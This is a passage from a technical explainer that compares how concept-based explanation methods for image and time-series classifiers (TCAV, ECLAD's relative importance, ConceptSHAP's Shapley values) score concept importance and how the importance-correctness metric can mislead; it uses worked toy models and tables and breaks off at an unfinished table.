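### Empty groups

Combining lists doesn't help when a method finds no aligned concepts in any class. For this case, Holzapfel and colleagues set a fixed penalty for representation correctness but give no value for importance correctness.

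This affected entire comparisons. In one of their datasets, every series contains either an upward or a downward bump, and the direction decides the class. ConceptSHAP and MultiVISION, a method that clusters the stretches of input that strongly activate neurons, received the fixed penalty for representation in every run on this dataset, so neither had any aligned concepts. Holzapfel and colleagues still report that ECLAD-ts outperformed them on importance correctness. On another dataset, with two channels, ECLAD-ts was the only one of four methods to achieve any alignment, and its mean IC was again the highest.

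The meaning of the losing methods' values depends on how the software handles the missing average. If it counts the average as zero, a list with unaligned scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 has an IC of (0 − 0.1)/0.2 = −0.5. If it assigns the value for chance, the same list has an IC of 0. If it skips the run, the list has no IC, and a method that usually fails would look better than it is because only its successes would enter its average across runs. In all three cases, we learn little about the importance scores, because the methods failed to locate the deciding features, which representation correctness had already shown.

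The unaligned group can also be empty. In the simplest of the three synthetic time series datasets, one class contains a particular pattern and the other contains only background. A network can recognise the second class by its uninterrupted background, so Holzapfel and colleagues count this background as a deciding feature. Every primitive in the dataset is then important, and a concept is unaligned only if its mask is too far from all of them. A method that locates everything well may therefore have no unaligned concepts. Counting the missing average as zero would give an IC of 1.0 to a list that gives all concepts the same score and so does not distinguish between them. On AB, with its plus sign and irrelevant background, identical scores always give zero.

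### More concepts can hide a mistake

Every concept counts equally in its group's average, however many pixels it covers. A method can therefore improve its IC by adding harmless entries to the list.

Suppose an explanation has one letter concept with a score of 1.0 and one background concept with a score of 0.6. Its IC is 0.4. If the method then splits off two more pieces of background and gives both a score of zero, the unaligned average falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and IC doubles to 0.8. The explanation still wrongly gives the first background concept a score of 0.6.

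The number of concepts a method returns depends mostly on its settings. Posada-Moreno and colleagues extracted ten concepts each with ECLAD and ConceptSHAP, and 25 clusters per class with ACE. On a dataset with two classes, ACE could therefore have up to 50 concepts. If 45 of them were unaligned, one background concept with a score of 1.0 would raise their average by about 0.02. Among eight unaligned concepts from ECLAD, the same mistake would raise the average by 0.125. If anything, this difference favours ACE, as long as its mistakes are isolated.

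Posada-Moreno and colleagues also varied the number of concepts that ECLAD extracted from a DenseNet-121 trained on the version of AB with more symbols. With five, ECLAD grouped several irrelevant symbols into one concept. With ten, the symbols had separate concepts. With 20 or 50, ECLAD began to slice up the letters, so that the centre of the B and its surroundings became different concepts. The slices of important letters still had the highest importance scores.

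The scores don't shrink just because a letter has been cut up, but IC still depends on the number of concepts. If ECLAD cut the top letter from the first example into three slices and each kept its score of 1.0, the aligned scores would be 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4. Their average would rise from 0.7 to 0.85 and IC from 0.6 to 0.75, only because the low-scoring letter would have less weight. If a slice around the edge of the letter fell beyond the alignment threshold, its high score would move to the unaligned group and lower IC instead.

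Holzapfel and colleagues have handled the choice of the number of concepts in two ways. For ECLAD-ts, they tried 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20 concepts and combined all the results, so no method depended on a single favourable setting. The spread in their results therefore reflects the number of concepts as well as differences between networks. In *CENDRe*, for methods that need a fixed number, they tried five values between 2 and 10 and reported results for the one that located the primitives best. Choosing by location is fairer than choosing by importance, because it does not directly select the setting with the best importance result.

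### Two other ways to summarise the scores

Some of these problems are specific to the formula and would disappear with a different summary of the same scores. One option is the aligned share, which is the total importance of the aligned concepts divided by the total importance of all concepts. In the first example it is 1.4/1.7 = 0.82. The graded version of IC from 2026 also divides by the total. Another option is the outranking rate, which is the fraction of all pairs of one aligned and one unaligned concept in which the aligned concept has the higher score, with ties counting as half. In the first example the aligned concept scores higher in all six pairs, so the rate is 1.0.

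The next table shows all three summaries for variations of the first example. The scores are invented, and neither alternative comes from the original ECLAD paper.

| Scores | IC | Aligned share | Outranking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| All scores multiplied by ten | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 added to every score | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Top aligned score raised from 1.0 to 4.0 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
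| Top unaligned score raised from 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| The same, plus two unaligned concepts with zero | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| All five scores equal | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The aligned share rises when an aligned concept gains importance, as it should, and it ignores concepts with a score of zero. Its weakness is that its chance level depends on the proportion of aligned concepts. If all scores are equal, as in the last row, the share equals that proportion, which is 0.40 here but would be 0.80 if four of five concepts were aligned. A share of 0.82 is far above chance in the first case but barely above it in the second. IC avoids this problem because its chance level is zero whatever the group sizes.

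The outranking rate also has a fixed chance level of 0.5, and extreme values or a shifted zero don't affect it. It would be the same for raw and recentred TCAV scores as long as none of them were below 0.5. But it ignores how far apart the scores are. If the unaligned concepts scored 0.39, 0.38 and 0.37 instead of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the rate would still be 1.0, even though the explanation would rate the background nearly as important as the second letter. IC would fall to 0.32.

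IC and the outranking rate are most useful together. If IC is low but the outranking rate is near 1, the method has ranked the concepts correctly, and the low IC comes from the sizes of the scores, which may be distorted by one dominant concept or a misplaced zero. If both are low, the method has ranked irrelevant concepts above the deciding ones, and rescaling the scores will not correct the order.

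## What do TCAV, relative importance and Shapley values each measure?

TCAV scores, relative importance (RI) and Shapley values can conflict for the same network even when calculated correctly. TCAV measures how consistently a concept raises or lowers a class score, while RI measures how strongly the class scores respond to the concept's pixels. A Shapley value depends less on the network's responses than on how much the concept helps to recover the correct labels.

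A very small model makes these differences easy to calculate. As in AB, class A images contain a letter A and a plus sign, and class B images contain a letter B and a plus sign. Let *a*, *b* and *p* be 1 if the A, the B or the plus sign is present, and 0 if it is not. The score for class B is

2*b* − 0.01*a* + 0.01*p* − 1

and the score for class A is the same number with the opposite sign. Images of class B have a class B score of 1.01 and images of class A have −1, so the model is always right. It relies almost entirely on the B. Erasing the B from an image lowers the class B score by 2 and changes the prediction, while erasing the A or the plus sign changes the score by only 0.01.

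### TCAV counts signs

TCAV starts with a probe, a linear classifier that separates the activations of a concept's examples from those of random images. The concept vector *v* has length 1 and points at right angles to the probe's flat boundary, towards the concept's examples.

The next step is to calculate, for each image *x* of a class *k*, how fast the class score changes when the activations move a little way along the arrow. This rate is the directional derivative:

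*S*(*x*) = ∇*h<sub>k</sub>* · *v*

Here ∇*h<sub>k</sub>* is the gradient of the class score at the image's activations, and the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

In the small model, the gradient of the class B score is (2, −0.01, 0.01) for the B, the A and the plus sign. The concept vector for the plus sign is (0, 0, 1), so the derivative along it is 0.01 in every image, which gives the plus sign a TCAV score of 1 for class B. The B also gets 1, and the A gets 0 because its derivative is always negative. After recentring, the scores are 1 for the B and the plus sign and −1 for the A. All three absolute values are 1, so IC is 0.

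*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) explains that TCAV discards the size of the derivatives because their scale is unknown in advance, which makes the raw values hard to compare. The share of positive signs always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the layer or network, and doesn't depend on the length of the concept vector. For instance, FastCAV subtracts the mean activations of all examples from those of the concept's examples, while another method subtracts only the mean of the random examples. The resulting vectors differ in length but point the same way, so they give identical TCAV scores.

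The derivatives in the small model are the same for every image, and the way Posada-Moreno and colleagues set up ACE has the same effect. They took the activations from the average pooling near the end of each network. In the standard versions of ResNet, DenseNet and EfficientNet, which account for four of their five designs, a single linear layer turns these activations into class scores. The gradient of a class score is then the same for every image, so a concept vector gives a positive derivative either in all images of the class or in none. (With two classes, the sign would also be constant if they used gradients of probabilities.) Each run of TCAV therefore gives either 0 or 1, and any value in between must come from averaging the 50 repetitions.

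### A significant concept can still be unimportant

To test a TCAV score for significance, the user trains many concept vectors on resampled examples and many others on random images alone, then compares the two sets of TCAV scores with a t-test. This is the test in the published code. The original paper instead compares the concept's scores with a fixed value of 0.5. Schrouff and colleagues noticed the difference, asked TCAV's developers about it, and followed the code.

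Both versions test whether a concept's score differs reliably from chance, not whether the concept has much effect. If the concept vectors in the small model were accurate, the plus sign would score 1 in every repetition and easily pass the test.

Schrouff and colleagues found this problem in a trained network. Their BARS experiment used noisy black images, each containing a red or green bar that was either horizontal or vertical. The label was the bar's orientation, which was independent of its colour. A three-layer network reached an accuracy of 99.97% on the training images and 100% on the test images. A linear classifier could also separate red from green bars using the network's activations, so the network had encoded colour even though the task did not require it.

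TCAV correctly identified orientation as influential in all three layers, but it also found colour significant in two of them. The derivatives for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but TCAV loses this difference because it counts only their signs. The supposed influence of colour also changed direction, with a move from red towards green raising the class score in the first two layers and lowering it in the last.

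Colour is very unlikely to have decided any of the test predictions, because the network got every one right and colour carried no information about the label. It may still have shifted the class scores slightly, as the plus sign did in the small model. If so, TCAV detected a real influence that was too small to matter. That would make the result less of an error, but readers told that colour is "significant" are likely to conclude that repainting a bar could change the prediction.

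### Votes that change from run to run

A tiny error in the concept vector can also reverse the sign of a weak influence. Suppose the classifier in the small model gives the plus sign the vector (−0.01, 0, 1) instead of (0, 0, 1), a tilt of about 0.6 degrees. The derivative for class B becomes 2 × (−0.01) + 0.01 × 1 = −0.01, and the TCAV score drops from 1 to 0, because the error multiplied by the strong response to the B outweighs the weak response to the plus sign.

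Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, show why collecting more examples may not help. A concept vector varies with the examples sampled, and its variance is roughly inversely proportional to their number, but the sign of the estimated derivative may not stabilise as examples are added. If a concept's true derivative is zero, even a very accurate estimate falls just above or just below zero, so each vote is still equally likely to go either way. The plus-sign concept has a true derivative of 0.01, so enough examples would eventually fix the derivative's sign, but the tilt would have to stay below about 0.3 degrees.

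The usual remedy, Multi-TCAV, is to train several concept vectors on separate sets of examples and average their scores. This has a cost when the number of examples is limited, because each vector gets fewer of them and becomes less accurate. Schnoor and colleagues instead use all the examples for one vector and replace the all-or-nothing vote with a gradual one:

α-TCAV = average over the images of Φ(α × *S*(*x*))

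Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 when the derivative is zero. A derivative near zero therefore counts as about 0.5. The parameter α sets the curve's steepness, and the formula approaches ordinary TCAV as the curve gets steeper.

For the small model, the choice of α makes a large difference. These are the recentred scores for class B:

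| α | B | A | Plus sign | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | −0.68 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Schnoor and colleagues derive two ways to set α, assuming normally distributed errors. The first uses a single concept vector and gives the same average as Multi-TCAV with no more variance. The second turns each vote into the probability that the concept's true influence on the class score is positive.

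That probability is useful when the sign is in doubt, but it does not measure the size of the influence. With enough examples, we could be almost certain that the plus sign's derivative is positive, and its probability would approach 1, as the B's would. The version of α-TCAV that matches Multi-TCAV also reproduces an average of sign votes. So α-TCAV makes the results more repeatable, but it would need a gentle curve, like the one with α = 1, to distinguish an influence of 0.01 from one of 2.

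### Relative importance uses the size and location of the response

ECLAD keeps the size of the response and measures it only where the concept occurs. Each pixel already has a list of activations from four layers, *d*. ECLAD makes a matching list of gradients, *g*, by enlarging the gradients of those layers to the size of the image. The pixel's sensitivity for class *k* is

*s<sub>k</sub>* = *g* · *d*

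If a pixel had only two activations, 3 and 0.5, with gradients of 0.2 and −0.4, its sensitivity would be (3 × 0.2) + (0.5 × −0.4) = 0.4. If the class score changed linearly with the activations, it would fall by exactly 0.4 when both dropped to zero.

ECLAD then averages the sensitivities of all pixels in the concept's masks, once over the images of class *k* and once over all other images. The difference is the contrastive sensitivity:

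CS<sub>*k*</sub> = average in images of class *k* − average in all other images

Posada-Moreno and colleagues subtract the second average because a concept can raise the score for class *k* in images of every class. They regard this as a bias rather than something that distinguishes the classes. If the concept occurs only in images of class *k*, there is nothing to subtract.

Each concept now has one contrastive sensitivity per class. ECLAD takes the one with the largest absolute value, keeps its sign, and divides it by the largest absolute value across all concepts and classes. The result is the concept's relative importance.

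In the small model, we can treat each symbol as a single pixel with an activation of 1. The B has a sensitivity of 2 for class B and never occurs in class A, so its contrastive sensitivity is 2. The contrastive sensitivity of the A is 0.01. The plus sign has a sensitivity of 0.01 for class B in the images of both classes, so its contrastive sensitivity is 0. Dividing by 2 gives relative importances of 1 for the B, 0.005 for the A and 0 for the plus sign.

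IC is therefore about 0.50. The missing half comes from the letter A, whose low score is an accurate description of the model.

If the coefficient of *a* were +0.01 instead of −0.01, the presence of an A would slightly lower the score for class A, and the letter's relative importance would be −0.005. Posada-Moreno and colleagues call concepts with negative scores "counterfactual" and concepts that count in favour of a class "attributive".

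Averaging the sensitivities over a concept's pixels in one image also shows how the class score responds to the concept in that image, so an engineer can check a single rejected casting. TCAV also calculates a derivative along the concept's direction for each image, but it does this for the whole image rather than the concept's pixels, even if the concept doesn't occur in the image. For example, when TCAV scores the letter A for class B, it uses only images without an A.

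### What relative importance can miss

RI averages over pixels, so it does not measure a concept's total contribution. Suppose a letter covers 1,000 pixels with a sensitivity of 0.002 each, and a dot covers 10 pixels with a sensitivity of 0.02 each. The letter contributes 2 to the class score and the dot 0.2, but the dot's RI is ten times as high. The dot's RI would be the same even if it occurred in only one image out of a hundred.

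Subtracting the averages can also hide a strong influence. Suppose the small model's class B score were 2*b* − 0.01*a* + 5*p* − 6. The model would still classify every image correctly, because every image contains a plus sign. The plus sign would have a sensitivity of 5 in both classes, so its relative importance would still be 0. But erasing the plus sign from a class B image would lower the score from 1 to −4, and the model would classify the image as A.

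A relative importance of zero therefore means that the concept does not help to separate the classes in this dataset. The concept can still have a large influence on the prediction for an image from outside the dataset. TCAV would give the plus sign a score of 1 here. This time the high score would be a useful warning, although IC would still count it as an error.

Gradients can also miss a concept that the class score depends on, because the score can stop responding to small changes in it. Schrouff and colleagues describe this problem, known as saturation, for TCAV's derivatives. Suppose the activation for the letter B is 3 whenever the letter is present, but the next layer treats everything above 1 as 1. The model behaves as before, and erasing the B still changes the prediction. But lowering the activation from 3 to 2.9 has no effect, so the gradient and the sensitivity are both zero.

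RI then gives the letter B a score of 0. The letter A has the largest remaining contrastive sensitivity, 0.01, which RI scales up to a relative importance of 1. The wrong letter now has the top score, but IC is still 0.50 because both letters count as aligned.

Saturation can also come from a network's last step, which converts class scores to probabilities. ECLAD's definition describes the network's output as class probabilities. If the gradients are those of the probabilities, the most certain predictions count least. With two classes, the gradient of a probability *q* is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but about 0.01 at 0.99. The same activations would count about 25 times as much in an image with a predicted probability of 0.5 as in one with 0.99. Using the gradients of the class scores instead avoids this source of saturation.

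Schrouff and colleagues propose a remedy called integrated conceptual sensitivity, which adds up the gradients along the path from a baseline, such as the activations for a black image, to the activations for the actual image. In the saturated example, with a baseline of zero, the gradient is 2 as the B's activation rises from 0 to 1, and 0 as it rises from 1 to 3. The sum is therefore 2, which is the true effect of the letter. On BARS, the method did not find colour significant.

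However, the result depends on the baseline. Schrouff and colleagues tested several, including white images and activations that produce an uncertain prediction. They made another by subtracting part of the concept's direction from the image's activations. With that baseline, the integral simplifies to the class score before the subtraction minus the score after it. This is easy to interpret, but the subtraction can produce activations that no real image would cause, much like the photographs with missing pieces in the tests of ACE.

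### Completeness measures what a set of concepts can recover

ConceptSHAP starts with a set of concepts instead of a single one. For each patch of an image, it measures how close the activations are to each concept's direction and sets values below a threshold to zero. A small additional network, *g*, estimates the layer's original activations from these values alone, and the rest of the original network classifies the image from that estimate.

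Yeh and colleagues define the completeness η of a set of concepts *S* as

η(*S*) = (accuracy with *S* alone − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

Completeness uses the best accuracy that any choice of *g* can achieve. If the network is right 98% of the time, the concepts alone allow 86%, and guessing gives 50%, completeness is (0.86 − 0.50)/(0.98 − 0.50) = 0.75. Accuracy is measured against the recorded labels, not the network's own predictions, so a concept that would help correct the network's mistakes also adds to completeness.

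In the small model, the letter B alone has a completeness of 1, since its presence or absence determines the class, and the plus sign has a completeness of 0. The letter A also has a completeness of 1, even though the model barely responds to it. This is because the additional network *g* can learn to produce the activations of a B whenever there is no A, and the rest of the model then classifies the image correctly.

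Yeh and colleagues keep the rest of the original network in this calculation, partly so that completeness takes its structure and parameters into account. This ties the measure to the network to some extent, because *g* could not use the A if the network had not encoded it. But completeness can't show which of two encoded letters the network normally uses, because *g* can translate one into the other.

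### How Shapley values divide the credit

If we scored each concept by how far completeness falls without it, both letters in the small model would get 0. The Shapley value avoids this by considering every possible set that the concept could join. For a concept *i* out of *m*, it is

*s<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! × (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*! ] × [ η(*S* with *i*) − η(*S*) ]

The sum runs over all sets *S* of concepts that do not contain *i*, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of concepts in *S*. The factorials weight the terms so that the sum equals the average rise in completeness when concept *i* is added, taken over every possible order of adding the concepts one at a time.

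For the letter B, there are four such sets:

| Set it joins | Weight | Rise in completeness | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Plus sign | 1/6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| A | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| A and plus sign | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.5. The letter A also gets 0.5 and the plus sign gets 0. IC is a perfect 1.0 because both aligned concepts share the top score and the unaligned one has zero.

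Yeh and colleagues justify Shapley values with four axioms that no other way of dividing completeness satisfies together:

- Efficiency: the scores of all concepts add up to the completeness of the full set, which is 1 in the small model.
- Symmetry: two concepts get equal scores if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them.
- Dummy: a concept that never adds anything gets zero.
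- Additivity: scores for a weighted sum of two completeness measures are the weighted sums of the separate scores. This makes it possible to calculate scores for each class and combine them into an overall score.

The plus sign gets zero because of the dummy axiom. The two letters get equal credit because of the symmetry axiom, since they contribute equally to completeness. So the axioms guarantee a fair division of completeness, but they don't establish that completeness is the right thing to divide.

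### Estimating the values

The number of possible sets doubles with each additional concept. Ten concepts form 1,024 sets, and 53 form about nine quadrillion. Yeh and colleagues kept 53 concepts for a network trained on animal photographs, so they used kernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a regression.

Posada-Moreno and colleagues used Monte Carlo sampling in their own version of ConceptSHAP. This usually means drawing random orders of the concepts, adding the concepts one at a time and averaging the increases. They set the number of samples to 100 times the number of concepts, or 1,000 for ten concepts. In the small model, a letter adds 1 in half of all orders and 0 in the other half, so the standard error would be about 0.016 with 1,000 random orders and 0.05 with 100. Sampling error alone is therefore unlikely to explain large mistakes in the scores. With ten concepts,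 they could have calculated the values of all 1,024 sets with similar effort.

The additional network *g* is more likely to cause trouble. The definition requires the best *g* for every set of concepts, so it must be retrained each time. Suppose an implementation instead trains *g* once, with all the concepts of the small model, and then sets the missing ones to zero. If *g* had learned to use only the B, the A alone would have a completeness of 0. The scores would be 1 for the B and 0 for the A, and they would switch if *g* had learned to use only the A. They would then depend on how *g* was trained as well as on the information in the concepts.

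An experiment on film reviews shows how Shapley values differ from direct influence in a real network. Yeh and colleagues extracted four concepts from a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. One concept, harsh criticism with words such as "worst" and "awful", had a Shapley value of 0.280. Another, milder negative wording such as "not" and "too", had a slightly higher value, 0.306.

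They then appended five typical phrases from one concept at a time to every test review. The average prediction, where lower means more negative, started at 0.516. Harsh phrases lowered it to 0.103 and mild ones only to 0.364. In the published conference version, Yeh and colleagues added a control with random sentences, which left the average almost unchanged at 0.498.

So the concept with the lower Shapley value had by far the stronger effect on predictions. Yeh and colleagues suggest that mild wording contributes more to completeness because it identifies weakly negative reviews that harsh wording would miss. This is plausible, and it makes the ranking correct as a measure of information. Still, the difference between 0.280 and 0.306 is small for estimated values. The four published scores add up to 0.90, but under the efficiency axiom they should add up to the stated completeness of 0.97.

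### Three answers for one model

The small model now has three different explanations, each calculated correctly:

| Score | B | A | Plus sign | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV for class B, recentred | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Relative importance | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

RI best reflects how this model reaches its predictions, but Shapley values have twice its IC. IC is higher when both letters have high scores, because either letter could decide the label. It does not depend on which letter the model uses.

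If the letters swapped roles and the class B score were 0.01*b* − 2*a* + 0.01*p* + 1, the model would rely on the A and predict class B whenever the A was missing. RI would rise to 1 for the A and fall to 0.005 for the B. The Shapley values would stay the same, because each letter would still carry all the information about the class. IC would not change for any of the three methods.

A concept can be sufficient for inferring the class or for producing the model's prediction, and completeness measures only the first kind of sufficiency. Knowing whether an A is present is enough for a person, or for *g*, to name the class. But adding an A to an image of class B does not make the original model answer "A", and removing the A from an image of class A does not change the answer either, so the letter A is neither sufficient nor necessary for this model's predictions. The letter B is both, because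 adding it to a class A image changes the answer to "B" and removing it from a class B image changes the answer to "A".

Shapley values do better than TCAV when concepts work together. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a label that depends on whether an odd number of features is present. With two symbols *x* and *y*, the class score could be *x* + *y* − 2*xy* − 0.5, which is positive only when exactly one appears. Knowing one symbol gives no better accuracy than guessing, and knowing both gives the answer every time, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

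TCAV would miss both symbols. Moving towards *x* raises the class score when *y* is absent and lowers it when *y* is present. If the two symbols are equally common, each case makes up half the images in the class with exactly one symbol, so the TCAV score is 0.5, or 0 after recentring. Yeh and colleagues attribute such failures to TCAV's assumption of a simple first-order relationship between concept and output.

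RI also uses gradients, but here it gives both symbols a relative importance of 1. In images that contain *x*, the sensitivity to *x* is 1 if *y* is absent and −1 if *y* is present. These two kinds of image belong to different classes, so the contrastive sensitivity is 1 − (−1) = 2, and the same holds for *y*. Comparing classes can therefore detect an interaction that counting signs within one class misses.

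### The objections to TCAV and Shapley values

Posada-Moreno and colleagues object that TCAV ignores how strongly a prediction responds, so marginal influences can change a score greatly. The small model and BARS both support this. It may also explain why ACE, on the ResNet-34 trained on AB, gave high scores to some of the several concepts it extracted from random background patches. Each repetition used the same group of patches, so a slight tilt in the concept vector could easily recur in all 50 repetitions and give a background concept a score close to 0 or 1.

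They also argue that TCAV has trouble when a network's activations are not centred on zero, because different concepts may then lie in similar directions. This objection is weaker for the derivatives themselves, because we can add a constant to an activation and adjust the next layer to compensate without changing the model's outputs or gradients. A linear classifier with an adjustable boundary can still find the same concept vector.

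RI does change, because it multiplies gradients by activations. Suppose the activation for the letter A were 11 when the letter is present and 10 when it is absent, and the constant in the formula compensated for the extra 10. The letter's sensitivity would be 0.11 instead of 0.01, and its RI would rise from 0.005 to 0.055, although every prediction would stay the same.

Posada-Moreno and colleagues argue that Shapley values are unreliable for concepts that occur together or replace one another, such as the A and the B. On the same ResNet-34, ConceptSHAP gave low scores to two aligned concepts and high scores to two unaligned ones. They suggest that this limitation of Shapley values or a flaw in the extracted concepts could be the cause. The concepts could be flawed because ConceptSHAP needs only enough information to keep the network accurate and may take a shortcut.

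Sharing credit cannot produce this result by itself. If ten letter concepts carried the same information, each would get 0.1, but dividing by the largest score would raise each to 1. IC falls only when an unaligned concept also carries information about the label. If the small model had a fourth concept whose mask was on the background but whose value depended on which letter was present, that concept and each letter concept would get a third of the credit, and IC would fall from 1.0 to 0.5. ConceptSHAP's coarse masks make such a case plausible. The Shapley value would then correctly measure the information, and the error would come from the extraction or the mask.

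The number of classes and concepts also affects which method is practical. ECLAD calculates gradients for every image and every class, so Posada-Moreno and colleagues recommend it mainly for datasets with fewer than about 20 classes. They consider ACE a better fit for datasets with around 1,000 classes, since it can process each class separately. ConceptSHAP works well with many classes but requires a lot of computation when there are many concepts.

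## Which importance method does best in the published comparisons?

ECLAD usually had the highest importance correctness in the original study of image networks, and its adaptation ECLAD-ts had the highest in a 2025 study of time series. Both studies come from the institute at RWTH Aachen University that developed the two methods and the metric, so neither is an independent test. They also compare whole methods, each of which scores the concepts it extracted. Higher importance correctness may therefore come from better concepts as well as from better scoring.

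### The design of the ECLAD study

Posada-Moreno and colleagues used six synthetic datasets and two sets of photographs from MVTec-AD, a public collection of images of industrial products with marked defects. The synthetic datasets are AB, Big-Small, CO, colorGB, ABplus (AB with more irrelevant symbols) and isA. In isA, the network must classify a blue letter as either an A or any letter from B to H. The researchers expected networks to take a shortcut by detecting only the A.

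They trained five network designs (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0 and VGG-16) on each dataset, using 20 random starting points for each combination of design and dataset. They then applied ECLAD, ACE and ConceptSHAP to each of the resulting 800 networks. With this many networks, a few odd cases are unlikely to put a method ahead.

However, the three methods did not work under equal conditions. ECLAD clustered activations from up to 200 images per class, which covers every image in the synthetic datasets, while ACE used segments from only 20 images per class. ECLAD also combined four layers of the network, and the other two methods used one each.

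The methods differed in how much their settings had been tuned. Posada-Moreno and colleagues kept the original paper's settings for ACE, but examined ECLAD's settings on ABplus and the leather photographs from MVTec-AD, two datasets also used in the comparison. ConceptSHAP sets a patch's value for a concept to zero if it falls below a threshold. The original recommendation for this threshold was 0.2, but Posada-Moreno and colleagues searched from 0.1 down to a ten-billionth and chose a ten-millionth. With a threshold this low, almost any patch that slightly resembles a concept keeps a value for it, which may have made ConceptSHAP's concepts more diffuse than necessary.

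### Three explanations of one network

The ResNet-34 trained on AB shows what the three methods can make of the same network:

| Method | Letters | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| ECLAD | Separate concepts for A and B; the B and one other aligned concept score high | Plus sign and three other unaligned concepts score near zero |
| ACE | B extracted but scored too low; A appears only in a mixture with random patches | Plus sign extracted; several concepts consist of background patches, and some score high |
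| ConceptSHAP | Two concepts on the B, none on the A; two aligned concepts score low | No concept for the plus sign; two unaligned concepts score high |

ECLAD comes closest to the answer key, but Posada-Moreno and colleagues describe only two concepts as important, and neither is the one they identify as the letter A. Leaving out the A would be correct if the network relies mostly on the B, although IC would still be below 1.

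ACE's mixture of the letter A and random patches is a different kind of problem, because the mistake happened before scoring. No importance score can be right for both parts. A high score would wrongly make the patches important, and a low score could understate the letter's importance.

ConceptSHAP's omission of the A is easier to defend because the method only needs enough concepts to preserve the network's accuracy, and the B alone can do that.

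### Most combinations, or all experiments?

For the overall comparison, Posada-Moreno and colleagues combined the results of the 20 networks for each dataset and design. They present the results for AB, CO and leather, which they consider representative of the whole study. They report that on these datasets, ECLAD had the higher IC for most combinations of dataset and network.

Their list of main findings includes the stronger claim that ECLAD's importance scores outperformed those of ACE and ConceptSHAP in all experiments. This conflicts with the earlier statement, where "most" implies exceptions. ECLAD could still have led on every dataset if its results are averaged over the five designs, which would fit the conclusion's statement that it outperformed the others across all datasets. The safest reading is that ECLAD did best in most combinations.

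The IC values appear only in plots, so we can't calculate the size of ECLAD's lead or how far behind it was in the exceptions. The plots also leave out five of the eight datasets, including Big-Small, where one distance threshold has to work for two letter sizes, and colorGB, where a concept for the letter's irrelevant shape would count as aligned. Results on these two would have been harder to interpret, but they would have shown whether ECLAD still leads when the sorting of concepts is less reliable.

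Posada-Moreno and colleagues also report that ACE and ConceptSHAP produced uninformative concepts and scores on two sets of photographs without an answer key: the metal castings, and images of retinas that a DenseNet-121 had sorted into five stages of diabetic eye disease. In the retinas, ECLAD gave its highest score, 1.0, to tiny bulges in the blood vessels. It gave 0.8 to fatty deposits, and 0.7 and 0.57 to two concepts for blood vessels. All of these resemble signs that doctors use.

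Doctors also look for large haemorrhages, but none of ECLAD's ten concepts corresponded to them. Posada-Moreno and colleagues conclude that the network does not use every sign that matters to an expert. They may be right, but ECLAD could also have merged the haemorrhages with something else. Without recorded features, we can't tell whether the network didn't learn to use haemorrhages or ECLAD failed to identify them as a concept.

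### Better concepts or better scores?

The largest weakness of the comparison is that each importance method was tested with a different extraction method. The comparison applied relative importance only to ECLAD's concepts, TCAV only to ACE's, and Shapley values only to ConceptSHAP's.

Suppose ECLAD has an IC of 0.80 and ACE has 0.30. The following table shows two situations that would produce these scores. All the numbers are invented.

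| Concepts | Importance score | IC if scoring is the cause | IC if extraction is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLAD's | Relative importance | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ECLAD's | TCAV | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| ACE's | Relative importance | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| ACE's | TCAV | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The study measured only the first and last rows, which are the same in both situations, but the practical advice would differ. If scoring is the cause, someone who already uses ACE could keep its concepts and replace only TCAV, but this would barely help if extraction is the cause.

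Posada-Moreno and colleagues already had most of what they needed to measure the two middle rows. Relative importance requires a mask and the network's activations and gradients, and they had computed masks for all of ACE's concepts. TCAV requires example images of a concept, which they could have taken from the regions inside ECLAD's masks.

The ResNet-34 results suggest that both causes play a part. Mixing the A with random patches is a failure of extraction. But ACE locates features like the plain green B well, so the B's low score more likely comes from TCAV. One network is not enough to show which cause matters more.

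### A cheaper score for factory images

*Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues, 2023) uses ECLAD's concepts but replaces relative importance with another score, because relative importance takes too much computation on large industrial datasets.

Their score first reduces all the class scores for an image to a single number *g*, which measures how far apart they are. With two classes, *g* is proportional to the difference between the two class scores. With more classes, it is proportional to their standard deviation. The next step is to calculate the gradient of *g* for every pixel of the image and add up the absolute values within the concept's mask:

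*r* = Σ<sub>pixels in the mask</sub> |∂*g*/∂*x*|

Here *x* is the value of a pixel. The importance score is the average of *r* over all images that contain the concept, divided by the largest such average for any concept.

This takes one evaluation of the network per image, however many classes there are. According to Posada-Moreno and colleagues, relative importance takes one evaluation for each pair of concept and class, which would be 120 per image with 20 concepts and six classes. According to the original ECLAD paper, it takes only one evaluation plus one per class, or seven in this example. Relative importance needs more evaluations on either count, but how many more depends heavily on how the software calculates it.

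The new score also favours concepts that cover many pixels, because it adds up the gradients instead of averaging over pixels as relative importance does.

The study did not calculate IC or compare the score with other methods. It trained a DenseNet-121 for each of three inspection tasks, and the researchers compared the concepts with the features that human experts look for:

| Task | Classes | Most important concepts | Other concepts |
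|---|---|---|---|
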